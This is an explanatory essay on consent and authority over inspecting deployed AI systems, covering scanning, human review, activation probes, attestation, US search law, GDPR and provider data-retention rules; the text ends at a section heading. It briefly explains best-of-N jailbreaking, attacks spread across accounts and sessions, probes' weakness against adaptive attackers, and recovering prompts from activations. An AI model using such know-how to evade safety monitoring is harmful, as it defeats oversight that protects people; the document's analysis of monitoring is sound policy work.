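# Who May Authorize Inspection of a Running AI System: Consent, Monitoring and Compulsory Access

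## What can be inspected, who is involved, and what consent means

When an organization puts an AI model to work, text flows through it all day. Questions go in, answers come out, and computers belonging to one or more companies keep some trace of both. Inspection means any look at such a running system: at its inputs and outputs, at its internal state, or at the code and weights in use. (Weights are the billions of numbers that training produces. In practice they are the model.)

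A hospital may want to inspect a running AI system to learn how often it gets patients' histories wrong. A model developer may want to catch customers who use its model to write attack software, and a regulator may want to check that a company's advertised safeguards are switched on. Others have good reasons to keep inspectors out, since prompts can contain medical records and trade secrets, and model weights are worth stealing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential, and that outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work. Anyone who writes or judges an inspection policy therefore has to decide whose refusal, if anyone's, should stop an inspection.

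### One request through a hospital's assistant

Stanford Health Care runs an assistant, ChatEHR, inside its electronic health record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,075 trained users and more than 23,000 sessions in ChatEHR's first three months. A related hospital, Stanford Medicine Children's Health, runs an internal chatbot on Microsoft's Azure cloud with models from OpenAI, according to the trade magazine 24x7. Together, these examples illustrate a common arrangement in which a hospital offers its staff an assistant that uses one company's model and runs on another company's machines.

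Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) describes how ChatEHR handles a physician's question. The physician opens the assistant in a patient's chart, picks a date range and the kinds of record to include, and types a question, such as whether the patient has had chemotherapy recently. The question goes to a function server, the program that runs the hospital's side of the exchange. The server calls one service to fetch the patient's record and another, the router, to choose a model and send it the request. The router also handles logging.

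The prompt that reaches the model is therefore much longer than what the physician typed. It contains the question, the record, and the hospital's system instructions, which are standing directions on how to answer. Only about 35 percent of ChatEHR queries were under 120,000 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. The model's layers turn these tokens into activations, which are long lists of numbers passed from each layer to the next, and the last layer produces the answer one token at a time. Some assistants also make tool calls, in which the model outputs a request to look something up or take an action, and other software carries it out.

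Every request leaves records. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed four large commercial vendors and found that all of them count the tokens in each request and can trace the request to a customer's account. The text itself may be stored in the hospital's log, the cloud company's, or both.

| What exists | In the hospital's case | Who can ordinarily see it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The physician's question and the patient's record | The physician and the hospital; the cloud company's software, and its staff in limited cases |
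| System instructions | The hospital's standing directions | The hospital; the cloud company, as part of the prompt |
| Activations | Numbers computed from the prompt | Software on the cloud company's machines; a person only after deliberate capture |
| Output | The answer or summary | The same people as the prompt |
| Tool calls | Lookups or actions that the model requests | The hospital, whose software carries them out; the cloud company, as part of the output |
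| Logs | Copies of conversations; account, time and size of each request | Whoever keeps them |
| Weights | The model itself | The company that made it; the cloud company stores a copy |

The model's maker hardly appears in the right-hand column. Microsoft states that prompts and outputs on its service are not available to OpenAI. *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, likewise states that model makers cannot enter the accounts in which their models run. But if a hospital bought access directly from the maker, one company would be both maker and host.

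### The parties, and the people who are not parties

The provider makes a model and serves it to others. The host owns the machines the model runs on and may also be the provider. The deployer, here the hospital, uses the model in its own work or product; a provider's contract would call it the customer. The end user, here the physician, is the person whose words or tasks go into the system. An auditor is an outside body that tests or examines the system and reports on it. The state may be involved as a regulator, a police force, a court or an intelligence agency.

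The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes a table of who should hold what when these parties do not fully trust one another. The provider keeps its weights and does not access the customer's data stores. The customer decides what data goes in and what the logs retain, but never sees unencrypted weights. The operator of the machines keeps the service running but should not be able to read the weights or the contents of memory. The table lists seven parties and does not include the patient.

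That omission is typical, and it matters a good deal for consent. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) imagines an email company that analyzes messages for marketing. Alice and Bob both agree to this. Alice then writes to Bob about Carol, and the company learns a great deal about Carol, who agreed to nothing. Real archives contain many people in Carol's position. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a system that imitates one person from that person's messages, and acknowledges that 2,949 people in the archive never explicitly consented.

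Carol would presumably like fewer people to read her mail. But the system might hurt other third persons, such as the target of a break-in planned with a model's help or a patient whose doctor relies on a faulty summary, and they would want more inspection. Shah and colleagues estimate that ChatEHR summaries contained an average of 0.73 hallucinations (statements with no support in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradict it) each. The hospital could only get those figures by checking a sample of real conversations against real charts. So the same patient has an interest in both keeping the chart private and having somebody check the summary against it.

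Ansari treats each role as a possible adversary. For example, an end user may spread a harmful task over many accounts, and a company that serves a model may lie about which model it is running. An inspector may therefore be asking permission from the party whose conduct is being inspected.

### Five kinds of inspection

Most inspection is software scanning traffic. On Microsoft's service, filters check prompts and outputs for harmful content, and a separate system looks for signs of repeated abuse. Scanning usually produces a flag or a category. The patient's chart goes through the scanner, but no person learns anything from it unless a flag leads someone to look, so the intrusiveness of scanning depends mostly on what happens after a flag.

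Often a person reads the text. Microsoft's reviewers can open only prompts that the monitoring system has flagged or that belong to a suspicious pattern, and they need a manager's approval. People also read for quality. At Stanford, clinicians checked whether software had sorted 100 randomly chosen queries into the right medical tasks and agreed with it 73.5 percent of the time, which suggests how much automated review alone can miss. Reading gives the inspector context, but it exposes more than scanning does because a stranger learns what is in the chart. Some customers can have human review switched off, though Microsoft warns them that abuse detection may then be less accurate.

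An outsider can avoid reading other people's words by testing the system with their own prompts. A test that uses an invented patient record exposes no patient or physician, though a persistent tester may get the system to reveal the hospital's system instructions. The test shows only how the system behaves on the inputs the tester thought to try. Most outside assessments today rely on public products and information. Brundage and colleagues consider this valuable but insufficient, because it rarely shows under what conditions a company ran its own evaluations, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. A more basic limitation for the hospital is that testing the provider's public chatbot does not test the hospital's assistant, which adds its own instructions and records.

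Examining the model's internals is the least familiar kind of inspection, and it can be automatic too. Researchers at Google DeepMind train probes, small classifiers that use the activations from a middle layer to score, for example, whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) combine a probe with a full language model, using two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower threshold pass, those that score above the upper one are flagged, and the language model decides the rest. It was needed for fewer than 10 percent of prompts, and the combination missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone. The work fed into probes that now run in live use on Gemini, Google's model. The researchers say their approach did little against attackers who adapt to the defense.

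Probes are attractive partly because activations can carry information that does not appear in the answer, such as whether the model represents a statement as true. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes a tool for running probes on live traffic. The main difficulty is matching activations to requests, because a server processes many requests in one pass.

Activations are not anonymous, because someone who also has the model can use them to recover the prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard language models different prompts almost surely produce different activations, and gives a method for recovering the prompt. Someone with the activations for every position at one layer tries candidates for the first token until the model's activations match the captured ones, then keeps that token and goes on to the next.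 For a prompt of *T* tokens and a vocabulary of *V* tokens, this takes at most *T* × *V* tries, and a good guessing rule needs far fewer. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, with the small model GPT-2, the method recovered every token, in 28 seconds on average. It also recovered ten-token prompts perfectly from two larger models. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) addresses the same problem and locates the difficulty in the computation needed to find the text, since only one text can be the right answer.

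These prompts were short, and a hospital's prompt can exceed 100,000 tokens. But the maximum number of tries grows only in proportion to prompt length, so I would not want a privacy policy to rely on that difference in length.

Nikolaou and colleagues call activations "the prompt in disguise" and want the same data-protection duties to apply to them as to the text. A probe's score reveals only about as much as a scanner's flag. A policy on internals should therefore depend on whether the score or the activations themselves leave the machine.

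The remaining kind of inspection checks which model and which code are running. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) separates access to a system from verification of claims about it, and this check is a form of verification. It relies on trusted execution environments and attestation. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden from the machine's operator while they are in use. If the hospital's prompt were processed in one, the cloud company's administrators could not read it from memory. Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the code running inside such an environment. Before sending any patient's record, the hospital can check that this code matches the version it approved.

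This kind of check exposes almost nothing about patients or physicians, and it need not reveal the weights. But approved code can still contain a flaw or write prompts to a log, and NVIDIA lists both as outside its protections. The hospital also can't determine whether a model's summaries are accurate just by knowing which model is running.

### Consent, and three things that resemble it

Consent is permission from someone who could have refused. To be valid, it must be informed, free, specific and revocable. A hospital physician who does not know that the host's staff may read flagged prompts has not given informed consent to that. If the hospital requires physicians to use the assistant, their agreement is hardly free. Consent must also be specific, so agreeing to quality checks by colleagues does not cover abuse review by a cloud company. Consent is revocable if the person can withdraw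 it and the inspection then stops, although withdrawal cannot undo what has already been read.

Software can make some of this practical. *Who are you?* proposes that messaging platforms notify the other party before an AI assistant accesses a shared archive, honor a refusal for that conversation, and cut off access later if the person asks. A hospital could build something similar for patients, but this would leave gaps in its quality checks.

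Giving notice only means telling people that inspection happens. A banner on the assistant's opening screen may be honest and useful, and informed consent may require it, but a physician who clicks past it has not been asked to consent.

A contract can make inspection a condition of using a service. In June 2026 AWS blocked requests to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two Anthropic models, until a customer chose a setting that let AWS retain data and share it with the provider. By November, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, retained text from Fable 5 stayed with AWS. A hospital facing such a condition has some freedom because it can pick another model, but its physicians have less and its patients have none. Under Microsoft's terms, a customer with human review switched off may, after signs of serious abuse, be asked to switch it back on to reduce the risk of losing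 access, which leaves the customer a choice but puts pressure on it to agree.

Legal authority does not depend on agreement. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that in the European Union, a provider must give its testing documentation to a competent authority that makes a reasoned request, and an alert from an expert panel can lead the European Commission to request access to a model. The law that grants the power, including its purpose and procedure, limits this kind of inspection.

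Notice, contract, regulatory power and consent can all bear on a single prompt. For example, when a prompt consists mostly of a patient's record, the physician saw a notice, the hospital accepted a contract condition, and a regulator may have a power it has not used. The patient may have consented only to treatment.

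## Deciding whose permission is needed

Suppose a physician asks the hospital's assistant what dose of an opioid would kill a patient of a certain weight. This is an ordinary question in an emergency department, but the cloud company's filter flags it. One of the company's reviewers wants to open the prompt, which contains the patient's chart.

The hospital might claim a right to refuse because it promised the patient confidentiality, and the physician might claim the same right because she wrote the question. Someone worried about poisoners would reply that neither should be able to refuse, and the cloud company's lawyers would point out that everyone accepted the terms months ago. All four views are reasonable, but they cannot all be right about this prompt.

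### The hospital's claim

One reason to let the hospital decide, as the deployer, is that it promised to protect the chart. Patients will blame it, and may sue, if a stranger reads the chart without good reason. The hospital also knows more about how the system is used. A physician sees only her own prompts and a patient sees none, while the hospital knows that its emergency department asks about lethal doses every week. It can also negotiate with a cloud company, which no single physician can do. Contracts already tend to give the deployer this kind of choice. Microsoft's service, for example, offers the option to switch off human review to customers rather than to individual users.

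The hospital owes its duty of confidentiality to the patient, just as a lawyer owes one to a client and normally may not disclose the client's secrets for the firm's convenience. That duty gives the hospital a strong reason to refuse a reviewer access but much weaker authority to grant it.

A defender of the hospital can answer that hospitals routinely send charts to laboratories and billing firms, and nobody expects them to ask each patient first. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, permits this for treatment, payment and running the hospital, which includes checking the quality of care. Outside firms must agree by contract to keep the charts confidential. The law requires the patient's written authorization for certain other uses. This division seems sensible. The hospital's agreement is enough when an inspection serves the care the patient came for, but a cloud reviewer looking for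 poisoners does that only indirectly.

Hospital managers who suspect that the assistant invents allergies also have a motive to refuse any test that would prove it. The hospital's veto should therefore be weakest where the inspection concerns its own conduct. This is one reason legislatures give regulators powers that do not depend on the hospital's agreement.

### The physician's claim

In DuckDuckGo's June 2026 *Survey* of 1,944 American adults, 32 percent of those who used AI said they had told it something they kept from a friend, relative, colleague or doctor. (DuckDuckGo sells a private chatbot, so it has an interest in the subject.) A physician may ask a chatbot whether she misread a scan precisely because the chatbot is not her supervisor. If she expects her supervisor to read the log, she may stop asking, and her patients will be worse off.

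This argument is strong when someone is typing at home about her own illness. It is weaker in a hospital, where a physician's one-line question may be followed by a hundred pages of the patient's chart. If the sensitivity of the text gives someone a veto, the patient has a better claim to that veto than the physician.

Consent also requires knowledge, and end users have little of it. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 British chatbot users recruited without any mention of privacy. Of these, 91.0 percent thought a company's staff could read a user's chats, but only 39.8 percent had heard of this before, and 23.7 percent had read a chatbot's privacy policy or terms. Thirty-six percent wrongly thought that opting out of training would remove what a model had already learned from their data. In DuckDuckGo's sample, 43 percent knew none of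 six facts about how companies handle chats, including that the companies' employees can review them and that employers can open work accounts.

The companies share the blame. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You* (2026), Christakis found that every provider he examined reserves the right to have people read conversations, but only Google's Gemini warns users of this in the interface. Stanford University's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations* (2025) says developers' privacy documents are often unclear.

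Better-timed notice might help. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), computer science students used a simulated ChatGPT with a panel that appeared as they sent a message. The panel highlighted sensitive details and offered to remove them, make them vaguer or replace them with false ones. It raised the students' awareness of privacy. A hospital could use the highlighting but not all of the edits, since a false age or weight in a chart could lead to a wrong dose.

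It would also have to limit how often such a panel appeared. ChatEHR's early traffic was roughly 250 sessions a day, and physicians asked for consent each time would soon click without reading. The American legal scholar Daniel Solove has raised this objection more generally for over a decade. *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (Solove, 2013) criticizes the legal approach of giving people notices and choices, then leaving them to protect their own privacy. He argues that such consent is often not meaningful, but that having the state decide instead takes away the choice altogether.

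Solove also argues that we should judge the benefits and drawbacks of privacy cumulatively rather than person by person. In the hospital's logs, one prompt reveals little about a physician, but three years of prompts may show much of what she is unsure of. One refusal hardly affects a quality check, but if the physicians who make the most mistakes all refuse, the check will make the hospital's error rate look much lower than it is. A physician deciding about one conversation can't weigh either effect. She still has a real interest in keeping supervisors from browsing her questions, but limiting who may read the log, and for what purpose, would protect that interest better than letting her refuse in the middle of a shift.

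### The case for asking nobody

Permission normally covers risks to the person who gives it, as when a patient accepts the risks of her own operation. Someone who uses a model to plan a poisoning cannot accept that risk on behalf of the intended victim, who has the most at stake and is absent from the conversation. A rule requiring the user's consent to inspection would leave the decision to the poisoner, and people misusing a model would also be the most likely to refuse.

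A recent case makes this argument much more persuasive. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* (Lior, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT conversations for a disturbing fascination with extreme violence and suspended her account, but reportedly did not notify the police. The suspension came seven months before the shooting, and the company had judged that the account fell short of its threshold of "credible and imminent planning".

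OpenAI could flag those conversations only because its monitoring did not depend on her permission. But the case is weaker evidence that more inspection would have saved anyone, because the company had already looked at the conversations and the failure came in deciding what to do next.

Canadians largely accept this kind of inspection when the reason for it is violence or crime. The Angus Reid Institute's *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026) reports a survey of 4,005 Canadian adults, taken a month after the shooting, that included a question on whether the law should make AI companies report users to the authorities. Thirty-two percent wanted a duty to report even potentially illegal activity, and another 45 percent wanted one only for activity that is illegal. El Shennawy (2026) describes a survey of subscribers to the Canadian news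 outlet The Logic, in which 77 percent supported mandatory reporting of suspected imminent violence, though nearly all had reservations about trusting the companies with their privacy. Neither survey included a question about inspection itself. But companies would have to look for such activity in order to report it, and the stricter threshold that many Canadians prefer would require them to read more, since someone would have to decide whether the activity was illegal.

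One objection is that people also plan crimes by telephone, yet few conclude that the telephone company should listen to every call. There are two replies. Software can scan a conversation without anybody listening, and a model, unlike a telephone line, may supply part of the plan. The second reply is more persuasive, because a company whose product drafts a poisoner's instructions has a responsibility that a company carrying his calls does not. But it justifies only looking for serious misuse, not reading charts to improve a product. It also supports scanning everyone's conversations more readily than having people read them, because many of the people a filter flags will resemble the emergency physician.

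Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a way to draw these lines without relying on consent. As *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) summarizes it, privacy means that information flows in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from. Five features describe a flow: the kind of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information moves. When one clinician passes a chart to another in confidence, the flow fits the norms of medicine. If a cloud reviewer opens the same chart, the recipient changes, and probably the transmission principle too. Consent is only one possible transmission principle, so a flow can be proper without it or improper despite it. The theory gives policy writers less help with AI monitoring than with medical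 charts, because norms about monitoring are still forming while those about charts are old and fairly clear.

Tran and colleagues tested whether users think this way. They gave 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which someone shared the user's conversations. Seven details varied at random:

- the recipient
- the recipient's location
- the purpose
- the kind of conversation
- whether the user was asked, told or neither
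- whether the conversations were anonymous
- whether identifying details had been removed

Participants rated how appropriate each use was, out of 100. Neither the recipient nor the purpose had a detectable effect. Participants rated fighting terrorism no higher than improving the user's experience. Even for conversations shared with consent, anonymously and without identifying details, the estimated rating was only about 41.

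So these users did not accept having their chats passed on, even for a good purpose. But the scenarios were about sharing conversations with outsiders, not about a provider's own safety review. Someone rating thirty nearly identical paragraphs may also stop noticing who would receive the chats.

Surprisingly, participants rated uses they had been told about almost as highly as uses they had been asked about. The difference was 0.37 points with a standard error of 0.71, so the true gap is probably under two points. Uses they had not been told about scored 4.15 points lower than uses they had agreed to. People therefore seem to object mainly to not knowing, although Tran and colleagues describe this as an effect of informed consent.

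### Agreeing once to a rule

If people care more about knowing that inspections happen than about being asked each time, agreeing once to a published rule may be enough. Athletes accept random drug tests when they enter a competition, and tests that needed permission each time would catch very few cheats. Similarly, a hospital could tell new physicians that colleagues check a random sample of conversations and that the cloud company's reviewers may open flagged ones. Physicians would agree to this when they get their accounts, and nobody would be warned before a particular review.

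Consent only works if people know what they agreed to. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, told Congress that a website's visitors could make their choice with a single click. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) tested that idea in *The biggest lie on the Internet*, using a fictitious social network called NameDrop. They recruited 543 undergraduates. According to CIO's *Goodbye, firstborn children*, the students heard that their university was working with NameDrop and wanted them to evaluate it before launch. They then signed up as they would for any new service.

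Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch found that 74 percent of the students in their study skipped the privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" option. All the students saw the terms of service, which would take an average adult at least 15 minutes to read, but they spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Ninety-seven percent accepted the privacy policy and 93 percent accepted the terms. Those who declined had spent 90 seconds longer on the terms. Ninety-eight percent of the students missed the clauses in the terms about sharing data with employers and the National Security Agency, and about handing over a first-born child as payment.

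Some of the students probably assumed, sensibly, that their university had vetted the network, and hospital physicians would make the same assumption about an assistant their employer gives them. A physician's signature would then be evidence that she trusts the hospital, not that she knows the rule, so the hospital has to write a rule that deserves her trust.

*Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) quotes the philosopher Heidi Hurd's observation that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party". Solove thinks most privacy consent is too fictitious to have that power. American law often treats silence as agreement, but he thinks silence isn't evidence of anything. European law usually requires a positive act, which he considers better but impractical, because people receive requests from thousands of organizations and often cannot judge the risks. People also don't read longer notices, while short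 ones leave out important information.

He proposes that the law treat most consent as "murky". Murky consent would permit only limited use of data, and a regulator could declare it invalid at any time. Organizations relying on it would have duties to obtain it appropriately, avoid thwarting people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them, and avoid unreasonable risk.

These duties apply fairly easily to the hospital's rule. To obtain consent appropriately, the hospital would have to explain the rule when physicians aren't rushing through a first login. Physicians expect colleagues to check their work but may not expect a stranger at a cloud company to read it, so the hospital would have to disclose this prominently. Under the duty of loyalty, the hospital could not search the log for reasons to discipline someone when it had promised to use the log for quality checks. The duty to avoid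 unreasonable risk would favor removing patients' names before a reviewer sees the text.

Even if these duties protect people, Solove offers a reason for the hospital to ask for agreement. People want different things, and rules that settled every use of data in advance would override their preferences. This is a good reason to ask a shopper who likes trading data for discounts, but a weaker one for asking a physician whose employer expects her to use the assistant. Unless the hospital also lets her work without the assistant, a clear notice and an enforceable limit are more useful to her than a request for her signature.

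### When one person agrees for another

American courts have spent decades considering whether one person can let the police search something that another person also uses. These cases interpret the Fourth Amendment, which restrains the government and not private companies, so they do not decide what a cloud company may read. They are still relevant because the courts had to work out why one person's consent should ever bind another.

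In *United States v. Matlock* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court held that someone with "common authority" over a place can consent to a search that binds an absent person who shares that authority. Police had arrested William Matlock, a bank robbery suspect, in the front yard of the house where he lived, but did not ask him for permission to search it. Gayle Graff, who told them she shared his bedroom, let them in, and they found $4,995 in the closet. Common authority comes from mutual use of a place, with joint access or control for most purposes. People who live together on those terms take the risk that one of them will let a visitor in. Ownership alone does not confer this authority, so a landlord cannot consent to a search of a tenant's home.

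In *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006), police asked to search a married couple's house. The husband, who was there, refused. His wife then agreed, and an officer found a drinking straw with a powdery residue. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a present occupant's refusal prevails over another occupant's consent, so the search was invalid as to the husband. It reasoned from ordinary manners that no sensible visitor would enter on one tenant's invitation while another stood at the door telling him to stay out. The Court recognized exceptions for occupants in an accepted hierarchy, such as parent and child, and for cases where somebody's safety is at risk.

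The rule is deliberately formal. A person who would have objected at the door is not protected if he is asleep inside the house or sitting in a nearby police car, unless the police removed him to prevent his objection. In *Fernandez v. California*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2014) upheld the search of a man's apartment because his partner, a victim of his abuse, consented well after police had removed him.

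On this reasoning, the cloud company resembles a hotel. In *Randolph*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that hotel staff may enter a room to clean and repair it but may not let the police in. By analogy, the cloud company may run the software that keeps its service working, but storing the hospital's prompts does not by itself authorize the company to show them to others.

The hospital and its physicians look more like a hierarchy, and courts have let employers consent to searches of their employees' workspaces. In *US v. Ziegler* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that an employee had a legitimate expectation of privacy in his office, but that his employer could still consent to a search of the office and his work computer. An employer's position is stronger still if it gave prior notice. *Workplace Searches*, a legal guide from the Alameda County District Attorney in California, cites a state case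 in which a company's policy statement and the employee's written consent together defeated his claim to privacy. *Ninth Circuit Mostly Eliminates Private-Sector Workplace Privacy Rights in Computers*, from The Volokh Conspiracy, explains that private employers can consent to a police search but government employers cannot, so a public hospital might be unable to consent where a private one could.

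A dissent in the same litigation is more useful to a policy writer than the ruling. The employer in *United States v. Ziegler* had announced that it would monitor computer use electronically. Dissenting from the full court's refusal to rehear the case, Judge Fletcher argued that employees who knew this had not thereby authorized their employer to let the police into a locked office and take the computer. By the same reasoning, a general rule on AI inspection must explicitly mention both automated scanning by the hospital and reading by a cloud company if it is meant to cover both.

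These cases fit patients badly, and the hospital should not treat a patient's absence as permission. A mechanical reading of *Matlock* would go against the patient, who is always absent when a prompt leaves the hospital. But the Court justified its rule on absent occupants by the risk people take when they choose to share a home, and someone who arrives in an ambulance made no comparable choice.

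### Grounds other than consent in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, does not make everything depend on consent. Article 6 lists six grounds for using personal data:

- consent
- performance of a contract with the person
- a legal obligation
- someone's vital interests
- a public task
- legitimate interests that the person's own interests do not outweigh

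An organization that relies on legitimate interests has to identify the interest, show that it needs the data, and balance the interest against the effect on people. Public authorities cannot use this ground for their official tasks, so a public hospital would probably rely on its public task instead.

Health data need a further justification under Article 9. This can be explicit consent, the provision or management of health care, or, where legislation allows it, ensuring high standards of quality and safety. A clinician's check of summaries against charts fits the last two fairly well, but a cloud company's abuse review is harder to fit because it serves the company's own purposes. The GDPR also distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use data, from a processor, which acts on the controller's instructions. The hospital is normally the controller, which gives its claim to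 decide legal support. If the cloud company chooses its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal ground.

Besides meeting the usual conditions, consent under the GDPR must be unambiguous and as easy to withdraw as to give. According to the GDPR's recitals, which explain its articles, an organization should not rely on consent where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, such as when one is a public authority. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, extended this reasoning to employers in its 2020 guidelines on consent. It concluded that most data processing at work should rest on another legal ground, because employees are unlikely to feel free to refuse their employer. If a European hospital asked its physicians to consent to monitoring, their consent might therefore be legally invalid.

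If the hospital relies on another ground, it must still tell people what it does with their data. People whose data it uses for a public task or a legitimate interest may object, and it must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. This right is weaker than a veto, but unlike a banner on a login screen, it requires the hospital to respond to an individual's reasons.

The EU's AI Act is stricter about testing AI systems in real conditions before release. Article 60, as adopted in 2024, lets providers test certain high-risk systems this way, including those for emergency patient triage, for up to six months, with one possible extension of the same length. The people the system is tested on must give informed consent beforehand. Article 61 requires the provider to tell them about the test's aims, conditions and expected duration, any inconvenience, how to ask for a reversal of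 the system's decisions, and their right to refuse or withdraw without giving a reason. The provider must date and document the consent and give them a copy. After withdrawing, a person can demand the permanent deletion of their data. The Act waives the consent requirement for law enforcement tests if asking for consent would prevent the test, provided that the test does not harm the people involved and the tester deletes their data afterwards.

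European law doubts consent in one statute and insists on it in another because the people affected face different risks. A patient whose chart appears in a quality check may lose some privacy, but one whom an unfinished triage system sends to the back of the queue may die. The second case resembles a clinical trial, for which doctors have long had to ask patients' permission first.

### A decision table for the hospital

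Whose permission the hospital needs should depend on who could be harmed and what the inspector learns. Any outsider needs the hospital's agreement before seeing its prompts, because the outsider has no authority over the charts. Individual consent is worth seeking when someone wants the data for a purpose unrelated to care or safety, or wants to try an unfinished system on a patient. For most other inspections, notice and firm limits on use protect people better than signed consent, though a patient who objects should receive an answer. Local law may require more than the rules below.

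| Inspection | Obtain consent from | Notify | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software scans text, or a probe scores activations | The hospital, by contract | Physicians and patients | Nobody reads anything unless a flag follows, and individual vetoes would exempt misusers |
| Hospital clinicians read a random sample for accuracy | No individual; the hospital authorizes it | Physicians and patients | It serves patients' care, the readers already owe confidentiality, and refusals would distort the error rate |
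| The cloud company's reviewer reads a flagged prompt | The hospital, in advance and only for serious misuse | Physicians and patients | Possible victims cannot speak for themselves, but the company has no authority of its own over charts |
| Anyone reads prompts to improve an unrelated product | The hospital, and each physician and patient | Notice is not enough | The purpose is neither care nor safety |
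| An outsider tests the assistant with invented records | The hospital | The staff who run the assistant | The test exposes no real person's words |
| Raw activations leave the machine | The same people as for reading the text | The same people as for reading the text | Someone who has the model can recover the prompt |
| The hospital checks which model and code are running | The cloud company and the model's provider, by contract | Nobody | The check reveals almost nothing about patients or physicians |
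| A provider tries an unfinished system on patients | The hospital and each patient | Physicians; for patients, notice is not enough | The patient bears the risk of the system's mistakes |

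## Setting up routine monitoring of customers' traffic

A hospital that accepts scanning but restricts reading must still decide what the system logs, how long the log lasts, whose machines hold it, who holds the encryption keys, who receives an alert, and who may then open the text. It can choose only from the options the model's provider offers. OpenAI and Anthropic changed these options several times during 2026, partly because banks, hospitals and law firms objected to providers keeping their text.

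### What the log contains and who can unlock it

By default, OpenAI writes an abuse monitoring log when a company's software calls a model through OpenAI's API, the interface it offers to other programs. The log may contain the prompt, the response, and metadata such as a classifier's output. OpenAI keeps the log for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people.

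A log can also leave out the text of prompts and record only, for example, that an account sent one at 2:14 a.m. and that a classifier scored it as probably about poisons. This keeps a patient's chart out of the log and is enough to catch an account that triggers the classifier forty times. But if a message looked harmless when it was sent, no person or program can reread it later in light of what the same account has asked since. Much of the dispute in 2026 was about whether safety requires that kind of rereading and who should hold the text.

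The hospital can store the text in its own cloud account, or the provider can store it encrypted with a customer-managed key, which the hospital holds and without which nobody can read the records. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyers' guide from the consultancy Convective, treats these as different kinds of trust, because the provider does not store the data in the first arrangement but still stores it, encrypted, in the second.

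OpenAI warns customers who use their own encryption keys for its workspaces that they currently cannot back out, and that data encrypted with a key they abandon will be permanently inaccessible. A hospital that lost its key would also lose any evidence in its records that could identify a poisoner or clear the hospital.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Regulated organizations had come to expect zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's promise not to keep prompts and outputs after processing a request, subject to stated exceptions. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering ZDR for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. By November 9, the list in Anthropic's *Covered Models* had grown to six: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Claude Fable, which is generally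 available, and Claude Mythos, which only approved partners can use.

Customers who refused retention lost access to those models. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, a request to Fable 5 from an organization with retention switched off returns an error. These customers could keep using older models under ZDR, and could also switch on retention for a single workspace. A hospital, for example, might use Fable to draft staff schedules and an older model to read charts.

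Anthropic also restricted its own staff, who by default cannot read retained conversations. A small set of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless the safety systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

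The stated reason for the rule is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. One of Anthropic's examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. If each variation has a 0.5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92 percent. A filter that checks one prompt at a time may not flag any of them, but reviewing the account's requests together makes the 500 near-copies easy to detect.

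This example doesn't justify keeping a month of text, because software could catch the near-copies by storing only the last hour. Slow campaigns are a better reason to keep text that long. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, describes someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A security engineer might ask all of this at work, so the combination justifies a closer look but proves nothing by itself. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, mentions a real operation that Anthropic documented in September. It targeted roughly 50 organizations, and an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one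 session to the next.

Customers also have reason to want monitoring in case their credentials are stolen. If a thief uses a hospital's account, each request may look like ordinary hospital traffic, and only a comparison with the account's past behavior will reveal the change.

These cases show that some attacks are spread over many sessions, but not how many attacks a 30-day log catches that a week's log would miss. Anthropic's explanation of the rule gives no reason for choosing 30 days. Still, the company probably believed its own argument, since it predicted in a risk report quoted by Axios that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow.

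### What regulated customers objected to

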